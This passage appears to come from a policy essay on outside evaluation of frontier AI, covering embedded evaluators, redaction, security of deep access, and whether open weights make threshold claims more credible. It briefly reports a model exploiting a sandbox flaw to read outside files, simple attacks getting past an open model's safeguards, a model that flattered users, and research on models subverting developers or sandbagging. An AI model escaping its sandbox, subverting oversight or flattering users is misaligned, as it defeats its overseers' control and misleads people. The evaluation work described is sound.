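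Apollo argues that final tests could not have caught recent incidents such as the one involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because that incident arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for monitoring how companies use their models internally. But for claims about biological or cyber ability, only the third limit directly affects the score.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this kind of access. METR has six people there, with company computers and office space. They have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the company cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)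 reports that it can, however, require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an agreement for Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

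OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for narrower assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the four organisations get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints and training records. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

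Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project as a step towards embedding, with defined limits on access. The project's four areas of study follow the claims that Apollo's earlier *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) said every developer should be able to make. For example, a developer should be confident that training did not reward a model for subverting its developer, and that monitors would detect reasoning about doing so.

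*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, identifies seven matters that such arrangements have to settle: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo's four-month pilot is not continuous, although it could lead to a longer arrangement.

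GovAI wants evaluators to start with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's first assessments have a similar focus. Assessing these areas does not automatically improve evidence about biological weapons or hacking. An embedded evaluator could ask for a helpful-only version of the model, a long testing period and the ability to fine-tune, but only if the scope includes dangerous-capability tests. SecureBio's work with Anthropic may be more relevant to such tests because SecureBio has expertise in biological risk.

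### Whether outsiders can rely on the findings

Evaluators can have excellent access and still publish findings that nobody else can check. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection and discusses how to make the results useful. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made the related point that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

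METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

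OpenAI's terms for Apollo have similar limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is better than leaving the information out without comment.

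Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss, since Anthropic can withdraw its access. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR's pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 were unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest, and Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Neither fact resolves Gyges's concern about authority, because Anthropic can end the voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

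Accenture has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers, because its business, as Anthropic describes it, is helping companies and governments deploy AI. That work may also make it better at judging how customers use the models. Publishing its methods and terms would help outsiders decide how much weight to give its findings.

### Whether findings lead to action

Credible findings may still have little effect. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 adverse findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

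Developers do respond to some outside advice, as OpenAI did with the outside reviewers of its gpt-oss study, and they may have acted on more of these findings without saying so. A developer that tightened a filter after an outside report would count as having no documented response if it never mentioned the report. The 86 per cent figure is therefore an upper bound on inaction among these findings, if the researchers missed no public responses. It is still strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether their work changed anything.

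There is less evidence that governments responded. The researchers could track 211 adverse findings and documented some effect on policy for 40, with only one leading to binding action. They recommend borrowing from the oversight of food, drugs, transport and finance, where formal rules cover access, responses and follow-up. An AI developer could agree before a test to answer each significant finding in writing and let the evaluator check the fix.

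Embedded evaluators could make that follow-up easier because they stay after the first test. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability the day before a release, the finding improves the evidence but can protect the public only if somebody can delay the release.

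### Deep access without handing over the weights

Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learn how to bypass them, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version in a cyberattack. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its words can reveal details of its architecture. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another.

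During a test, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated this as low severity. The incident suggests that testers need strong containment as well as trustworthy staff, especially if they test hacking ability with the safeguards off.

Other industries already manage similar risks. Apollo gives the examples of financial auditors, who see confidential information, and chip factories, which handle competing clients' designs. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and access only to what the test requires. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators with developers can improve security as well as access, because developers can apply stronger controls to evaluators who work on the developers' own systems.

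How well these measures work depends on what the developer wants to protect. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as a new algorithm. Limiting how much data can leave the developer's machines protects the first kind. At 1 gigabyte a day, for example, copying a file the size of Ergo's smallest download (626 gigabytes) would take 626 days. The limit would not stop someone from remembering an algorithm, so developers usually protect the second kind with a nondisclosure agreement.

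Evaluators can fine-tune a model and read some of its internal activity through a suitable interface, without receiving the weights. Apollo suggests that developers could immediately start running a fixed set of tests, sent by evaluators, on earlier checkpoints. Direct access to the checkpoints would be better because evaluators could follow up on surprising answers.

Giving access to training data needs more caution. Apollo proposes starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two checkpoints whose behaviour differs sharply. The evaluator could also write instructions for an AI system to search the data. The developer would run the search and return the scores with a few of the most revealing examples, so the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run it honestly.

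Evaluators also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a good system has to protect both sides. Tlaie and Farrell likewise look for safeguards that would protect both evaluators and the developer's data during remote tests of a model's internals.

One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can run private tests on a private model without exposing either. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could in principle use one to prove that it released the same version an outsider tested. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate. Until then, evaluators who need deep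 access will mostly have to work on the developer's machines.

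## Does open release make outside threshold claims more credible?

Unlike outsiders who test a closed model in depth, those who download an open-weight model don't need the developer's permission. Hence the argument that open release makes outside findings about dangerous abilities more credible:

1. Anyone can test the same fixed weights, so others can check a finding.
2. Testers can remove the safeguards and train the model further, so they can find abilities that a public interface hides.
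3. The developer has no control over what testers publish.
4. Outside claims about open models therefore deserve more trust than outside claims about closed ones.

Several works support parts of this argument. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to one version of a model is important for replication. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, lists fixed checkpoints, repeatable test procedures and community review as possible benefits of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that open weights help researchers find flaws. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, add that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with what the model does. They also describe the view that review by many developers makes evaluations more credible, but warn that this benefit is "not automatic".

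Their caution is justified, because the three premises describe what testers can do, while a claim's credibility depends on what the testers did and how much the claim covers.

### Replication on fixed weights

Open weights let outside groups test the same model separately, as CAISI and UK AISI did with GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. The two institutes used different sets of hacking tasks. CAISI found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found the same on its narrow tasks. A flaw in one set of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, neither institute fine-tuned the model, so both could have missed the same ability.

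Suppose, as an invented example, that a test misses 40 per cent of capable models. If five teams run such tests and their errors are independent, all five will miss a capable model only about 1 per cent of the time (0.4^5). But if 30 of those 40 percentage points are models whose dangerous abilities only fine-tuning reveals, and no team fine-tunes, all five will miss a capable model at least 30 per cent of the time. Adding more teams that do not fine-tune will not lower that minimum.

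Two tests of the same weights can still differ in prompts, surrounding software, number of attempts and model compression. When their scores differ, as GLM-5.2's did on ExploitBench, a tester with the weights can change one part of the set-up at a time to look for the cause, without wondering whether a filter has changed.

Replication is hardest in biology. Test questions and transcripts can contain hazardous details, such as information about specific pathogens, so testers often keep them private. They may also withhold the expert scores they use for comparison, or the score that would count as crossing the threshold, as OpenAI did in the gpt-oss study. Without this material, someone who downloads the same model cannot repeat the test.

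This problem affects closed models just as much, and open weights make it somewhat easier to manage. A group with secret questions can run them on its own machines without showing them to the developer. The ARC Prize Foundation could not do this with Claude Fable 5. Trusted institutes can also share questions with each other, and expert scores collected once can be reused for many models. But the public still has to trust the few groups that hold the questions.

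### Whether testers use the access they have

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, looked at the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten organisations. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of the model after tampering. Developers may have run tests they did not report, and the count does not cover outsiders' work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers test their models rigorously for safety.

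Outsiders have often done no better, and fine-tuning the largest models is expensive. There is also no standard procedure. Casper and colleagues explain that the result of fine-tuning can depend on the data, the number of training steps and other settings, and that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another. If a team fine-tunes a model once and finds nothing dangerous, a different run might still reveal a dangerous capability.

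A defender of the argument can reply that not every team has to do this work. If one team brings out a dangerous ability and shares its method with trusted testers, those testers can check the finding on the same weights. Open-source tools such as the Safety Gap Toolkit, which tests models with and without their safeguards, make it easier to start. Few outsiders can run such checks on a closed model.

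People may also be more careful about what they claim when others can check it. But a lack of contradictory findings is reassuring only if somebody has probably looked for them. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model has a hidden dangerous ability at 30 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that outsiders would have found and reported the ability by now if it existed, their silence lowers the assessor's estimate only to about 26 per cent. If the chance of discovery is 80 per cent, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent. Outsiders are more likely to examine popular models near the frontier than the many others that developers publish.

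### Why release makes a below-threshold claim harder

Outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than most closed ones, but a claim that the model is below a threshold also has to cover later modifications. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold with less ability at release than a closed model would.

Whether the better test makes up for the harder claim depends on the test's error rates and the share of models above the threshold. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of models were above the threshold, and a negative result lowered a model's chance of being above it to 21 per cent with a poor test and to 4 per cent with a good one. Suppose instead that 50 per cent of models would be above the threshold, either as released or after later modification. Suppose also that the test misses 25 per cent of these, because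 testers cannot try future methods, and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the rest.

Of 1,000 such models, 500 could cross the threshold, and the test misses 125 of them. It correctly clears 475 of the other 500. So 125 of the 600 models with a negative result, about 21 per cent, could still cross the threshold. The assessor has a better test than the poor one in the earlier example but is no more confident, because the claim covers more.

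However, this compares two different claims. Later modifications also matter if the question is what an attacker could do after stealing a closed model's weights, and outsiders will usually have less evidence about those modifications. Testers of an open model can also limit their claim, for example to what a team with $1 million could achieve using methods known in December 2026. They can test the same weights again when better methods appear.

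A limited claim can be credible, but it can support a decision to release the model only if its spending limits are realistic. Casper and colleagues point out that a model may withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Who controls what testers publish

The case against developers controlling access is strong. Harrington and Vermeulen's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, studied six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It found that developers decide who gets access and can favour research that fits their priorities or threatens their business less. Developers could also suspend the accounts of researchers who tested their safeguards, and few had adequate appeals processes. Some of these practices may have changed since 2024,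 and embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI now have more access than outsiders had then.

Developers' commitments also leave room for discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25 per cent for third-party replication. In the framework, OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, but it does not firmly promise that anyone will repeat its tests.

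By contrast, Z.ai could not stop a competitor from testing GLM-5.3, because it released the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on use. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts in simulated tests, and that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Others can test the GLM-5.3 result on the same weights, but the Claude result is harder to confirm independently because Anthropic can change its filters and close accounts.

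Outside researchers aren't always free to test a model just because they can download it. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Testers who work with a model before its open release may also need the developer's approval to publish, as METR needed OpenAI's for its account of the gpt-oss review.

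Testers can also have reasons to favour a particular finding. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and CAISI is part of a government that competes with China. Readers need not dismiss their findings, because groups with other interests can repeat the tests. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute published a summary and a detailed report on GLM-5.3 on 30 October. When groups with different interests agree, bias is a less likely explanation, although they may share a mistake in method.

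### What the weights cannot supply

Some thresholds are about people as well as models. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, concerns whether a model gives novices meaningful help, which answers to test questions cannot directly establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that OpenAI's framework allows for deeper checks, which may include laboratory studies. Someone who downloads a model to run such a study still has to recruit participants, find a suitable laboratory, obtain ethical approval and keep everyone safe. The study by Gupta and colleagues needed hundreds of teams even though nobody carried out the plans.

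Having the weights still helps researchers who can organise such a study. They can give every participant the same version for months, without the developer changing a filter halfway through. If another group doubts the result, it can run a new trial with the same model. Researchers may also not need a full trial for a much weaker model that fails easier tests.

Hacking tests depend less on human participants, since a model can try to attack a simulated network by itself. Open weights therefore probably add more credibility to cybersecurity findings than to biological ones.

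### How access affects each kind of claim

The table compares how well each kind of access supports the two claims. It assumes that the testers are competent and that their test is a reasonable stand-in for the threshold.

| Access | Claim that the model is above the threshold | Claim that the model is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Strong: one valid success is enough, and others can check it on the same weights | Usually moderate at best: testers can train the model, but the claim has to cover later modifications |
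| Public API | Often strong: the model succeeded even with safeguards on, though the service may change before anyone repeats the test | Weak for the model, because safeguards may have caused the failure; better for the service as it was that day |
| Special access | Strong if the tester can publish enough detail, though few others can repeat the test | Potentially the strongest: the developer keeps the weights, so the claim can cover fewer versions, but testers need enough time and fine-tuning access |

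Open release makes an above-threshold claim more credible mainly by making it easier to check. For a below-threshold claim, open release allows better tests, but those tests also have to cover more.

The entry for special access describes what is possible, but most actual arrangements fall short of it. A tester who gets ten days with a helpful-only version and no fine-tuning may learn less than a well-funded team with an open-weight model. The claim also becomes much weaker if someone steals the weights, because attackers could then modify the model just as they could modify an open-weight model.

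*EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting a tester's access separately from the model's measured behaviour. Readers would then be less likely to treat a finding from a public API as equally informative as one from a fine-tuned open model. They could also see when a tester had the weights but only prompted the model.

### What a finding about one model implies about another

If an open-weight model is above a threshold, a closed model that does better on tests of the same ability is probably above it too. Outsiders without special access can therefore challenge a developer's claim that its closed model is below the threshold. They can show that a weaker open-weight model is above it and ask the developer to explain why its own model is not.

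GLM-5.3, for example, developed Firefox exploits, but AsiaOne reports that Irregular found it still trailed leading models on multi-stage attacks. If a regulator set a threshold at turning published fixes into working browser exploits, closed models that outperform GLM-5.3 at developing exploits would very probably cross it, even if their developers had published no such test. GLM-5.3's results would be weaker evidence about those developers' public services, where live filters might block the same work.

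Testers should compare open-weight and closed models on the relevant task, with similar tools and similar training where possible. A higher score on a general index is weak evidence of greater skill in biology, and a developer may have removed hazardous material from a closed model's training data. An open-weight model fine-tuned for hacking may also outperform a generally stronger model without similar training.

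A finding that an open-weight model is below a threshold implies little about stronger closed models. Kimi K3's poor result on ExploitBench, for example, would have been falsely reassuring about the most capable closed models. The result is more informative about closed models that are clearly weaker than Kimi K3 at the same tasks.

Open-weight models can also help testers judge their own methods. An open-weight model known to be above a threshold can serve as the positive control that Kaur recommends. Every team could run its test on that model and see whether the test detects the ability. If a team's test misses it, the team's negative finding on a closed model deserves little trust. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the test would detect sandbagging or an ability that another model expresses differently.

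Some questions can still only be studied on the most capable models. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that some had dropped projects on behaviours seen only in those models because they could not get suitable access. The gap between open and closed models has narrowed since then, but work on an open-weight model a few months behind may miss abilities that first appear at the frontier.

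### Credible tests and the decision to release

A credible test can come too late to affect the decision to release a model's weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 23 days after Z.ai published the weights, and the report from Japan's institute appeared 66 days after, so anyone who wanted the model could have downloaded it before either came out.

Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Removing an open-weight model from its main download site can make it harder to find but does not delete existing copies.

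Tests after release can still reduce harm. Browser makers can deliver security updates faster if they know a model can exploit published fixes, and DNA suppliers can improve their screening. Developers can also consider the findings before their next release. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, protective measures have to shift to the wider ecosystem because nobody can undo the release.

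Developers can get some outside evidence while they can still change their plans. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. That is about half the period the EU's code gives as an example. This evaluation could in principle have stopped or delayed the release, unlike the later public tests. However, outsiders had to rely on Z.ai's choice of partners.

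*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which developers open a model only when they can demonstrate that release is sufficiently safe. It recommends that government safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and test methods. Under this approach, the most demanding tests would come before release, which is irreversible. Developers would also have to make the kind of below-threshold claim that is hardest to support, so they would need either extensive fine-tuning tests or a wide margin of safety.

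Much of the added credibility doesn't require open release. Bucknall and Trager recommend "research APIs" through which trusted researchers could fine-tune a model and keep using the same version after newer ones appear. The researchers would also have access to related models that differ in size or training, which a single download of weights may not include. If developers also provided versions without safeguards, outsiders could run many of the tests that make open weights valuable.

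A research API would still let the developer decide who gets access. The independently mediated programme that Harrington and Vermeulen propose would solve part of this problem. The developer would also have to promise not to change the fixed version or veto unfavourable findings. Even then, far fewer people would test the model than if anyone could download it, and some work on its internals would be harder. For a model near a threshold, this smaller loss of scrutiny may be worth accepting to keep the option of withdrawing the model.

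Openness has benefits beyond threshold tests. Organisations can run a model without sending sensitive data elsewhere, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and use it to defend their own systems. Academics can study a capable model without a company's approval. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that keeping models under the control of a few companies concentrates power. It also argues that science needs more than weights. For example, researchers may need a model's training data to explain why it has a dangerous ability.

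The main argument against open release is that nobody can keep the model safe afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that even if a developer trains a model not to hack, anyone with the weights can retrain it to hack. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the question because it sells access to closed models, but the concern does not depend on who raises it.

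The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that assessors should look at marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. On that basis, the credibility of outside tests is a good additional reason to release a model that is far below any threshold, since the release adds little danger. It is a weak reason to release a model that may be the first openly available one above a threshold. If outside tests then confirm the danger, the finding will be highly credible, but attackers will already have the weights.
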